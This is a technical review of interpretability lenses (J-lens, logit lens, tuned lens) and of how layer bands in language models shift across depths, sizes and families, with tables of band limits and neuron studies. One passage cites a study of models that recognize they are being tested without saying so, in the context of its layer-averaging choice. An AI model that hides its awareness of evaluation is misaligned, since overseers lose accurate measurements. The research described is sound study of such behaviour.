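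In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens's accuracy on Sonnet 4.5 is near zero through most of the early layers. It rises slightly where the middle band begins, climbs slowly across the band and jumps in the last few layers. They take this jump to mark the end of the middle band.

One of their prompts shows the switch at a single token. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and read the layers at "ook", a piece of the word "crookedly". In the middle layers, the readouts included "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the top token became "edly", the next piece of the word. When the side task was to evaluate 3² − 2, the readouts went from "arithmetic" to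 "nine" to "seven", and then to the next token.

"edly" is easy to predict because the sentence is in the prompt, so difficulty cannot explain why it appears so late. The model may copy the token only in its last layers, or it may prepare "edly" much earlier while the J-lens ranks other tokens higher.

The design of the J-lens makes the second possibility plausible. The lens tends to favor lasting content, such as the instruction about citrus fruits, which applies to the whole sentence, over "edly", which matters at only one position. Some of the jump in accuracy could occur because this bias weakens near the end of the network.

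The next token also appears in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and used the J-lens to read the layers just before the model named one. The J-lens's ranking of ten candidate answers usually resembled the model's own, and the resemblance grew toward the end of the band. Because the item the model has in mind is also the next word, the match is weak evidence about whether the layers represent it as a concept or as a prediction.

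### Why the lenses have to agree at the end

In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of the three lenses, the readouts of the J-lens and the logit lens grew steadily more similar between about 62% and 92% depth. The tuned lens, which tends to predict the eventual output early, remained different from both. All three converged in the last few layers, where the cosine similarity between their lens vectors approached 1, the divergence between their readouts fell to zero, and they ranked the same token first almost everywhere.

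Some of this shift toward the next token has to happen in any transformer. As J_l approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, the J-lens approaches the logit lens, because the final normalization removes the scaling factor. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own output step, and the tuned lens has nothing left to correct. Next-token accuracy therefore has to be high by the last layer.

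How early the readouts settle on the output depends on the model and the lens, not on the construction. The logit lens ranks the right token first at a layer if the updates from later layers would not change the top token. If a model settled its prediction at 60% depth and its later layers added little, accuracy would be high from 60% onward. GPT-2 comes closer to this case, since nostalgebraist found that the eventual answer usually ranked near the top by the middle layers. The late switch in Sonnet 4.5 is therefore an empirical finding, but its abruptness is less certain because the published curve has only two sampled layers after 92%.

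The logit lens and the J-lens can also give the same readout and both be wrong about the output. Suppose the last layer adds the same vector to every activation. A small change to the activation then passes through unaltered, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity and the two readouts match. But the added vector might raise the score of "the" enough to change the top token, which neither readout would reflect. Convergence of these two lenses shows that the remaining layers pass small changes through nearly unaltered on average. Testing whether those layers also leave the prediction unchanged requires a comparison with the output, such as next-token accuracy.

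### Predictions that are present before they are readable

The tuned lens gives very different results on timing. On a prompt containing a fluorescent protein's sequence, it showed the next letter of the sequence from early layers onward, while the J-lens showed intermediate concepts. Those activations must have contained information that made the next token predictable.

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, used lenses of this kind to study where predictive information lies in the residual stream. They studied eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a tuned lens whose matrix has the form I + A_l, so A_l is its correction to the logit lens. The leading singular directions of A_l are the residual stream directions on which this correction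 acts most strongly. The researchers call the span of these directions the predictive readout subspace.

They then measured how similar this subspace was in neighboring layers, using the average cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. Similarity rose with depth, stayed nearly level, then fell. An automatic procedure placed one boundary where similarity was rising and another where it was falling, dividing the layers into three phases.

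| Phase | Average share of depth | Trained lens ranks the final token first | Logit lens ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising similarity | 20% | Up to about 35% of positions | About 1% |
| Plateau | 59% | Up to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Falling similarity | 21% | Still rising | 30–50% |

The trained lens found the final token surprisingly often even at layer 1, though the paper gives the rate as about 20% in one place and 28% to 33% in another. By the end of the plateau, it found the token at more than half of all positions, while the logit lens did so at no more than a tenth. The residual stream already contained information about the final token, but in directions that did not line up with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens caught up only in the last phase. It does not average over later positions, so its late rise also suggests that the jump in Sonnet 4.5 is not just a product of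 the J-lens.

Success at layer 1 is weak evidence that the model has begun to predict the next token. The residual stream there holds little besides the current token, and a trained map can learn on its own which tokens tend to follow it, such as "York" after "New". The map's constant vector b_l cannot explain this success alone, because a constant favors the same token everywhere and no single token is right at a fifth of positions. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, the tuned lens's advantage at early layers came almost entirely from that constant. The difference might come from the models or from how the researchers trained the lenses.

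The phases also call for some caution. The logit lens needs less correction near the output, so A_l should shrink toward zero. The similarity measure compares only the directions of A_l, not its size, and the directions of a tiny correction may be close to arbitrary. The fall in similarity at the end could therefore result partly from how the lens is constructed, much as the convergence of the three lenses does. The procedure also places one boundary in each half of the curve, so it returns three phases for any model. However, the boundaries moved little when the researchers changed the number of directions in the subspace.

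The updates that layers write to the residual stream are better evidence for a distinct last phase, because measuring them requires no lens. In that phase, the updates grew up to tenfold, and in seven of the eight models they also concentrated on fewer directions. MLPs contributed more than attention in both families. This pattern fits layers writing one result strongly into the stream.

The last phase also took up nearly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models. Each additional layer in a model lengthened the phase by 0.00 layers in Qwen2.5 and 0.11 in OLMo2, while the plateau grew by 0.89 and 0.62. A phase of eight layers would be a quarter of a 32-layer model but 8% of a 100-layer model, which may help explain why the late band in Sonnet 4.5 is so short.

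At more than half of positions, a linear map can recover the model's prediction before the last phase begins, so it is misleading to say that the model makes its prediction in the late layers. At the remaining positions, the model may form its prediction only in the last phase, or the earlier layers may hold it in a form that a linear map cannot read.

A lens can succeed before the model has computed its prediction, because the lens may compute from the activation something that the model computes only in later layers. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. A causal test would take two texts and swap their activations in the predictive subspace halfway through the model. If each final prediction then matched the text that the swapped part came from, the model would be using that information, and the late layers would mainly be translating it.

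### What the last layers add

The late layers strengthen the winning token, but some of their neurons weaken it. We might not expect this weakening if these layers mostly translate.

Each neuron in an MLP writes a fixed direction, w_out, into the residual stream, in an amount that depends on how active the neuron is. Multiplying this direction by the unembedding matrix gives W_U w_out, the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, an earlier study with the same first author as the work on Claude, used the shape of this distribution to sort neurons. In both of the following types, a few tokens stand far apart from the rest, so kurtosis is high:

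- A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of related tokens. One in a medium-sized GPT-2 raises the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
- A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. Another neuron in the same model lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

Kurtosis doesn't show which side the long tail is on, so the researchers also used skewness, which is positive when the tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side.

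In all five GPT-2 models tested, which differed only in their random starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onward. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous. Five Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, gave largely the same result, so the pattern probably isn't caused by GPT-2's use of one matrix for both.

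Lad and colleagues found the same order in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons peaked at about 85% of the depth, and suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of every model. After prediction neurons became rarer, logit-lens readouts kept moving toward the final output, in some models faster than before. The proportions varied a lot. In Phi models, suppression neurons reached about 25% of a layer, several times their share in the other two families.

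Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress than when it doesn't. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire just before a year. They suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could. If years have a combined probability of 90%, lowering all their scores by 1 reduces it to 77%, which still leaves a year as the best guess.

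Lad and colleagues used the ending "-ing" to test whether neurons jointly estimate the next token. They trained linear classifiers on the activity of prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers using several neurons did much better than those using one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the model may not combine it as the classifiers do.

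Some late neurons change the model's confidence without favoring any token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found one in the last layer of a medium-sized GPT-2. It has unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on token scores, because it writes in a direction nearly perpendicular to the unembedding vectors. Instead, it increases the size of the residual vector. The model's final normalization divides by that size, so all the scores shrink together.

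Scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three tokens correspond to probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores gives 67%, 24% and 9%, which keeps the order but makes the prediction much less certain. When the researchers forced this neuron's activity higher, the entropy of the prediction rose a great deal while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Random neurons from the last two layers had no comparable effect. A neuron writing in almost the opposite direction lowered the entropy. The mechanism may be more complicated in ordinary use, since higher activity in the first neuron sometimes reduced entropy.

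Next-token accuracy depends only on how the model ranks the candidate tokens, so a layer can change the model's probabilities a great deal without changing accuracy. Lad and colleagues call their final stage residual sharpening, but in some models, including Pythia, the entropy of the logit-lens readout sometimes rises in the final layers, which means that the prediction becomes less sharp.

Prediction and suppression neurons also tend to appear in the last layers of the newer model OLMo-7B, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times. In most of them, these neurons were mainly in the final layers, which run once after the loops. In one model, Ouro, the repeated block also contained them,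 so the first layers of each new loop had to convert the activations back from a form suited to output. This suggests a practical reason to prepare the output in the final layers, since no later layers have to undo that work.

Suppression alone does not identify a late layer, though. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) studied neurons that detect a particular current token and found that more than 80% of them wrote an update pointing away from that token. These neurons help remove the input from the residual stream rather than weigh candidates for the next token.

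This specialization also affects how researchers build the J-lens. The lens can measure effects on any later layer, and *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) explicitly includes a target layer in the definition. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the penultimate layer to avoid noisy tokens. They suggest that the last layer is heavily specialized for calibrating the prediction and contains less semantic content. The neuron in GPT-2's last layer that changes only confidence fits this explanation, because a lens that lists words can show its real effect on confidence only as noise.

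### Where should the middle band end?

Gurnee and colleagues call their placement of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and give no principled definition for it. They also note that next-token predictions sometimes appear within the middle band, so finding such a prediction is not enough to show that the band has ended.

A threshold on next-token accuracy would be easy to apply, but the result would depend on k and on the text. Every model would also cross the threshold eventually, because at the last layer the lens is the same as the model's output step. Lens convergence and the late rise in dimensionality have the same weakness. They can show how late a model turns to predicting the next token, but they would show an end to the middle band even in a model whose last layers did nothing special.

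Gurnee and colleagues do use a numerical rule for single features, a 10% threshold for how often an output feature's top lens tokens include the next token. Researchers could place the boundary where output features begin to outnumber the other features readable with the lens. They would then count features instead of judging by eye, but the 10% threshold is arbitrary, and a feature that often precedes a word does not necessarily cause the model to output it.

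A definition based on causal role would better match what the bands' names mean. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a middle layer should change the number of legs in the answer, while the same replacement in a late layer should mainly make the word "ant" more likely. The middle band would end at the depth where the effect on the concept's own word overtakes the effect on answers derived from the concept. This rule still requires a lens vector to make the replacement, but it does not depend on how readouts look.

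Existing experiments suggest that such a boundary would lie before 92% depth, or at least be gradual. Removing "France" between 75% and 92% depth made the model less likely to say the word under either instruction. Gurnee and colleagues interpret these layers as representing an intention to output the word, although the layers are in their middle band. MLP neurons also write to lens-readable features most strongly toward the end of that band, which suggests that preparation for the output begins inside it.

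The boundary may also depend on the question. On the arithmetic problem, Opus 4.5 still had to add 7 to 42 at a depth of roughly 79%. On an easier prompt, it might already be preparing its output at that depth. If so, a causal definition would give a range of depths for each model, and researchers would have to report the questions they used.

Because there is no agreed definition, it is safest to choose the layers before looking at the results. Gong and colleagues did this, choosing a separate band for each model. *U-Space* avoids the late boundary by reading every model at two-thirds of its depth, for instance at layer 42 of 64, although performance on its task varied considerably with depth.

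*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which looks for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so, instead applies the range from Sonnet 4.5 to another model. It averages J-lens readouts over layers 24 to 58 of 63 (38% to 92% of the model's depth). Fixing the range in advance prevents the researchers from picking whichever layers give the best result. But if the other model's layers turn to the next token earlier than Sonnet 4.5's do, the average will include layers that mostly show the next token.

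## Do the bands keep their place across model sizes and families?

Applying Claude Sonnet 4.5's range of layers to another model assumes that the bands are at the same relative depth in both. This seems roughly true of the end of the middle band but not of its start. In Sonnet 4.5 and five open-weight models, the middle band ends at 91% to 94% of the depth, but it starts anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

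Comparisons of activations show more agreement. Models from different companies form similar representations in a similar order, at roughly the same relative depths. But the effect of size remains unclear, because the models with known band limits also differ in family, depth and training.

### Band limits in six models

Gong and colleagues used CKA and four other measures to choose the band limits for the five open models. Each percentage for these models is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

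| Model | Layers | Middle band | Onset | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 12.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 12.5% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 15.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 12.5% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 42.5% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | – | About 38% | About 92% |

The decimals suggest more precision than the method has. If the numbering starts at 0, for instance, every percentage for the open models should be one to three points higher.

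The agreement on the end comes partly from the method, because every J-lens readout has to approach the model's output near the last layer, and Gong and colleagues placed the end just before the final rise in next-token accuracy. The numbers also don't show whether the late band takes up a fixed share of the depth or a fixed number of layers. A late band of four layers would put the end at 87.5% in a 32-layer model and 95% in an 80-layer one, while a fixed share of 8% would put it at 92% in both. The actual values, 90.6% and 93.8%, lie between these predictions. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase has nearly the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, which favors a fixed number.

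The onsets differ much more. In four of the open models, the middle band covers about 80% of the layers, but in Llama-3.3-70B and Sonnet 4.5 it covers just over half. This is weak evidence that large models need a longer early band.

Among the open models, the pattern depends entirely on Llama-3.3-70B, which has both the most parameters and the most layers. Within families, the onset is later in the larger Llama than in the smaller one (42.5% versus 12.5%), but earlier in the larger Qwen (12.5% versus 15%). Neither comparison isolates size, because the models in each pair come from different releases. Sonnet 4.5 adds little evidence about size because Anthropic has not disclosed how large it is.

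Judgment also affects the onsets. Three of the five are at exactly one-eighth of the depth (4 of 32, 6 of 48 and 8 of 64). This could be a real regularity, but researchers who place a boundary by eye might also settle on similar proportions without intending to. Qwen3.6-27B has several boundaries to choose from, since Blank and colleagues found four or five bands in its J-lens heatmap.

The two groups may mean different things by "onset". Gong and colleagues start the middle band after an early stretch in which the lens vectors change quickly. In Sonnet 4.5, the early layers instead form a stable block, and the middle band starts where kurtosis and autocorrelation rise. If the lens vectors of a 64-layer model changed rapidly until layer 8, then kept a stable arrangement with only weakly persistent readouts until layer 25, one group might place the onset at layer 8 and the other at layer 25.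 Gong and colleagues also require persistent readouts, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Similar limits do not mean similar readouts

Even when the middle band starts early, hidden concepts are not necessarily easy to read from its first layer on. Gong and colleagues ran preliminary tests to find a layer with a clear concept signal for experiments that needed a single layer. They chose layer 27 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 43 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B, 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, 58 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B and 60 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. These layers lie at 75% to 91% of the depth, well into the middle band of every model.

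The chosen layers vary less than the onsets, and Llama-3.3-70B's is the shallowest relative to the model's depth. That model's late onset therefore doesn't seem to delay when concepts become clearly readable. However, the researchers were looking for a layer that worked well, not necessarily the first or best one.

Models with nearly the same band limits can also differ greatly in how much the J-lens finds. Gong and colleagues gave three of the models 1,518 prompts, in three wordings, that each required a hidden concept several tokens long. They counted how often the concept's first token reached the top ten anywhere in the middle band.

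| Model | Middle band | First token found, by wording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.5–91.7% | 63–72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5–90.6% | 42–60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0–92.5% | 3–19% |

Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the hidden concept when it reads these prompts. If so, the band limits can be similar even when models solve the task in different ways. The wording that worked best for Gemma worked worst for Llama, so a test with only one wording could exaggerate or hide a difference between models.

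### Other Claude models and a base model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues repeated key experiments on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Concept swaps worked less often in Haiku, but at each size, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer more often than swaps along the other two lenses' vectors.

Some effects did depend on the model. When the researchers asked the models to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear in the readouts more often in larger models. In another experiment, they removed the ten most active lens vectors between 38% and 54% depth while the models described their experiences. Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still wrote coherently, but in a more detached style. Haiku 4.5's text became incoherent before its style changed.

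Haiku's middle band might begin at a different depth, so that the same percentages cover layers with a different role. A smaller model might also tolerate less damage. These experiments test what the content does, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. Computing the autocorrelation curve for Haiku would show whether the band begins at a different depth.

The researchers also compared a fully trained Claude model with its base model, which had learned only to predict text. They asked both to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In both models, the concept still reached the top five of the readout somewhere between 38% and 92% depth in nearly every trial. The base model's middle layers can therefore hold content unrelated to the word it is writing.

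Later training changed the content of the readouts. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the finished model's readout at 58% depth included "unsafe" and "dangerous" before the user had asked anything. At the same position, the base model's readout included words such as "pain" and "feels". This comparison uses the same layers in both models, so it doesn't show whether the band boundaries moved.

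Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the structure exists before the later stages of training. They do not know when it emerges during pretraining, whether it emerges gradually or abruptly, or how it scales with model size. Smaller models might have an equally rich middle band, a smaller one, a less reliable one, or none.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to replicate the J-lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, produced the most negative result for small models. The main test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 tested layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer the two were practically tied, with ranks of 220 and 221.

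In the small model, the logit lens gave the predicted token a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands in the early layers and reached ranks of about 5 to 38 only in the last two layers.

A coding error is an unlikely explanation. Replacing J_l with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, as it should, and the computed gradients matched a direct numerical check. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but increasing this to 150 hardly changed the result.

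However, this test does not contradict the results on Claude. The J-lens also predicted the next token poorly in Sonnet 4.5. Its advantage there was in finding hidden steps, which the GPT-2 test did not include. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there is less for a correction for changing coordinates to improve.

A second test is more relevant because it covered later tokens, which the J-lens is supposed to predict. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens's log probabilities for the next five tokens were 8 to 9 nats below the logit lens's. A nat is a unit of natural log probability, and a gap of 8 means the J-lens gave the token a probability about 3,000 times lower. In the medium model, the gap was smaller, growing from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to about 7.3 for the farthest.

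This is a failure to predict text, but the lens may still be finding concepts. If a passage about spiders continues "with eight long legs and", a readout of "spider" would describe the topic well but get no credit, because the word is not among the next five tokens. Log probability also heavily penalizes a lens that puts most of its probability on the wrong word.

In GPT-2, leaving out the first 32 tokens of each fitting sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost everywhere. Leaving out the first tokens made no meaningful difference in Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2's extreme activations near the start of a text may distort the average Jacobian, which could explain the difference. A fitting method that works for one model could therefore produce misleading bands in another.

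In the other experiment, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, only nine tokens ranked first, and they were generic ones such as commas and spaces. The lens's score had improved because it always ranked common tokens first. A next-token accuracy curve can rise for the same reason, so researchers should check which tokens produce the rise before treating it as a boundary.

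The GPT-2 results show that the J-lens is less dependable than the logit lens for reading next-token predictions in these models. The tests did not measure autocorrelation or look for hidden concepts, so they leave open whether the models have a middle band. A better test would begin with two-step questions that GPT-2 answers correctly. If it answers too few correctly, it may have little hidden reasoning for any lens to find.

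### When a model has half as many layers

Distillation is a more controlled way to change depth because it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the six-layer DistilGPT-2 with the 12-layer GPT-2 and found an average CKA of 0.92 when they matched layers by relative depth, but 0.75 when they matched them by number. They conclude that the smaller model compresses the larger one's sequence of representations into fewer steps instead of stopping halfway through it.

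The smaller model, DistilGPT-2, seems slightly ahead of GPT-2 at most depths. Its logit-lens readouts matched the next token 1.1 to 2.1 times as often as readouts from the corresponding GPT-2 layer, except at the last layer, where they matched it slightly less often.

DistilGPT-2 lost GPT-2's ability to tell which of two people received an object, but an attention head for another task kept its relative position. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should prefer endings above 32. GPT-2 relies on a head in the tenth of its 12 layers (layer 9, counting from 0). In DistilGPT-2, a head in the fifth of 6 layers (layer 4) has very similar attention patterns, with an average correlation of 0.945. Both heads are five-sixths of the way through their model. DistilGPT-2 gave valid years a total probability of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for GPT-2.

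DistilGPT-2's training started with copies of every other GPT-2 layer, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that functions move in proportion to depth. The two matching heads have the same number within their layers, so DistilGPT-2 may have kept a head from GPT-2. The high CKA between proportionally matched layers could have the same cause. To show that a shallow model arrives at the same arrangement by itself, researchers would have to train one from random weights.

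### Shared functions in vision-language models

Huang and Wang compared functions as well as heatmaps in vision-language models of several sizes from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They tested whether a model's readout contained a concept from an image, and whether the question put to the model changed which concept became accessible. If the image shows a red bicycle, a question about color should raise the rank of "red" and a question about the object should raise the rank of "bicycle". They also tested whether changing a concept inside the model affected its answers on different tasks.

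All three effects appeared across model families and sizes, even though the models differed in their internal organization, as the unusual Gemma heatmaps had already suggested. The same functions therefore appear more consistently across models than the same heatmap shapes.

### Do activations change in the same order?

Lens vectors describe how later layers respond to a direction, so the onset could differ between two models even if their activations develop in the same way. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared activations directly in 24 open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The models came from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

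They ran 2,048 web texts through each model and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations. The similarity of layer i in model A and layer j in model B is the average share of these neighbors that the two layers have in common:

similarity(i, j) = mean over texts x of |N_i(x) ∩ N_j(x)| / 10

Here N_i(x) is the set of ten nearest neighbors of text x at layer i, and N_j(x) is the corresponding set at layer j. The measure works even if the models have residual streams of different widths, because it compares only lists of texts.

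In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten neighbors of a text about ice climbing. Two random lists would share about 0.05 neighbors on average. Layer 30 of the Llama model gave ten entirely different neighbors, six of which also appeared at layer 40 of the Gemma model. The agreement therefore cannot come from an obvious resemblance between the texts that every layer detects.

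The earlier layers may have relied on a superficial feature, since many of the matching texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such feature for the later pair of layers. Their method shows that models group texts similarly at corresponding depths, but not that these groups reflect abstract meaning.

For every pair of models, the table of similarities had a statistically significant diagonal pattern, with the highest values at proportionally similar depths. Wolfram and Schein describe a shared progression that each architecture stretches or squeezes to fit its number of layers.

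The stretching may be uneven. In the ice-climbing example, the first pair of matching layers lies at 31% of the depth in Llama and about 48% in Gemma, which has 42 layers. The later pair lies at about 94% in Llama and 95% in Gemma. A single text cannot establish the general relationship, but it shows that two models can follow a similar sequence while reaching some stages at different relative depths.

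*Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) found a similar pattern, with some exceptions, in early language models such as BERT, XLNet and ELMo. In a comparison involving BERT-large, layers at the same relative depth were more similar than layers at different depths. But the lower layers of XLNet seemed to resemble the higher layers of BERT. Models within a family were also more alike than models from different families, so architecture and training objective can change which layers correspond.

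The diagonal also suggests that the grouping of texts keeps changing within the middle band, which fits the evidence that concepts play different roles early and late in that band. If the band were uniform, a layer at 45% depth in one model should resemble layers at 45% and 85% depth in another about equally, and the table would contain a large square instead of a diagonal. CKA may still show blocks in the same models, because it gives most weight to a few dominant directions, while nearest neighbors depend on finer differences. Wolfram and Schein note that some other similarity measures have not revealed a diagonal.

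These results make the late onset in Llama-3.3-70B harder to interpret. A comparison of Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, with Mistral-7B also shows a diagonal. If large models really used an extra 30% of their depth for early processing, the diagonal should bend strongly toward the later layers of Llama-3.1-70B. Measuring that bend would help show whether the late onset reflects the activations or only the way later layers respond to lens vectors.

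### What do deeper models do with their extra layers?

Extra layers could add new stages of computation or divide the same work into smaller steps. If they mostly added new stages at the end, the last layers of a shallow model would resemble the middle layers of a deep one. The diagonal pattern suggests that this usually doesn't happen. The match between the middle layers is more informative than the match at the two ends, where some similarity is unavoidable because the first layers of both models must represent the input and the last layers must predict the next token.

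Kim and Lim measured how much a layer's update depends on the layers just before it, relative to the size of the update. If deeper models take smaller and more independent steps, this ratio should fall with depth.

| Layers | Models | Pairs, earliest checkpoint | Pairs, final checkpoint | Groups of six, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.69, 0.80 | 1.38, 1.08 |
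| 24 | Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.62, 0.58 | 0.98, 1.23 |
| 32 | Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B, Amber-7B | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.54, 0.52 | 0.81, 1.40, 0.37 |

For pairs of neighboring layers, the ratio falls as models get deeper. This is weak evidence for finer steps, because the same decline is already present at the earliest checkpoint, before most or all of the training. In a deeper network, each layer probably contributes a smaller part of what the next layer receives, whatever the model has learned. Training multiplies this ratio by 1.6 to 2.1, without a clear relation to depth.

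The groups of six show no steady decline. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B both have 32 layers, but their ratios are 0.81 and 1.40. Deeper models may therefore take smaller steps between neighboring layers while still combining several layers into one computation. The measurements are averages over all positions in each network, so they do not show whether the extra layers serve the middle band in particular.

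Both explanations can be true. A model might spread its handling of ordinary text over more layers and use the added depth for longer chains of reasoning only when a question requires them. To test this, researchers could compare shallow and deep models on questions with two, three and four hidden steps, and record the relative depth at which each step becomes readable. Each step should appear at the same relative depth in both if the deeper model only stretches its computation, but should take up a smaller share of the layers, leaving room for more steps, if the model uses its added depth for new work.

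### When does the structure appear during training?

The joint effects that Kim and Lim measured grow during pretraining. In Pythia-410M, they gradually became concentrated in early layers, but not the first few.

This is evidence that training divides the network into regions with different properties. But the region they found does not clearly correspond to the middle band, because it lies closer to the input and the method does not measure readable concepts. The synergistic core that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found in the middle of Pythia-1B also emerged gradually. The two results suggest that training produces several kinds of structure across the layers, perhaps at different rates.

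Huang and Wang tracked readable concepts while training a vision-language model to connect images with text. Concepts from the image became readable early in training, but the model learned only later to make the right concept accessible for each question. If text-only models develop in the same way, persistent readouts might appear before later layers can use them flexibly. In that case, readouts alone would make the middle band seem functional earlier in training than it is.

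Text-only pretraining could differ, however, because a vision-language model learns to connect visual information to words. Measuring readouts and the effects of concept swaps at successive checkpoints during text-only pretraining would show whether the same delay occurs.

### The missing controlled test

To find out how size affects the bands, researchers need models that differ in as little else as possible. The Pythia family is a convenient starting point because its checkpoints are public and width and depth don't always increase together across its sizes.

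| Model | Layers | Length of residual vector |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 |

The 410M and 1.4B models have the same number of layers but different widths, as do the 2.8B and 6.9B models. The 1B and 1.4B models have the same width but different depths. If the onset moved only between models of different depths, the number of parameters would be an unlikely cause.

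Comparing bands across models would require building the lens the same way for every model, fitting it on the same text and measuring every layer. Researchers should also choose a rule for locating boundaries in advance, such as placing the onset at the first layer where autocorrelation reaches half its maximum and stays above that level for the next three layers. The rule should be able to return no onset, since otherwise it would find bands even in a model that changes steadily from the first layer to the last. Repeating the calculation on different samples of text would give a margin of error.

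Testing models with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture and the lens. This comparison is necessary because, in the 2020 study of early language models, the bottom layers of trained models resembled many layers of random ones. If the boundary rule found the same onset before and after training, that onset could not be evidence that the layers had learned different roles. It would also help to compare several training runs that start from different random weights, since the blocks that Nguyen and colleagues studied differed between such runs.

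Pythia may still be too shallow to settle whether the bands stretch in proportion to depth. An onset at 12.5% of depth would fall at layers 2, 3 and 4 in models with 16, 24 and 32 layers, so an error of one layer could make a fixed proportion look like a fixed number of layers, or the reverse. The test also needs deeper models from one family, preferably with 64 layers or more, where the two possibilities would give clearly different onsets.
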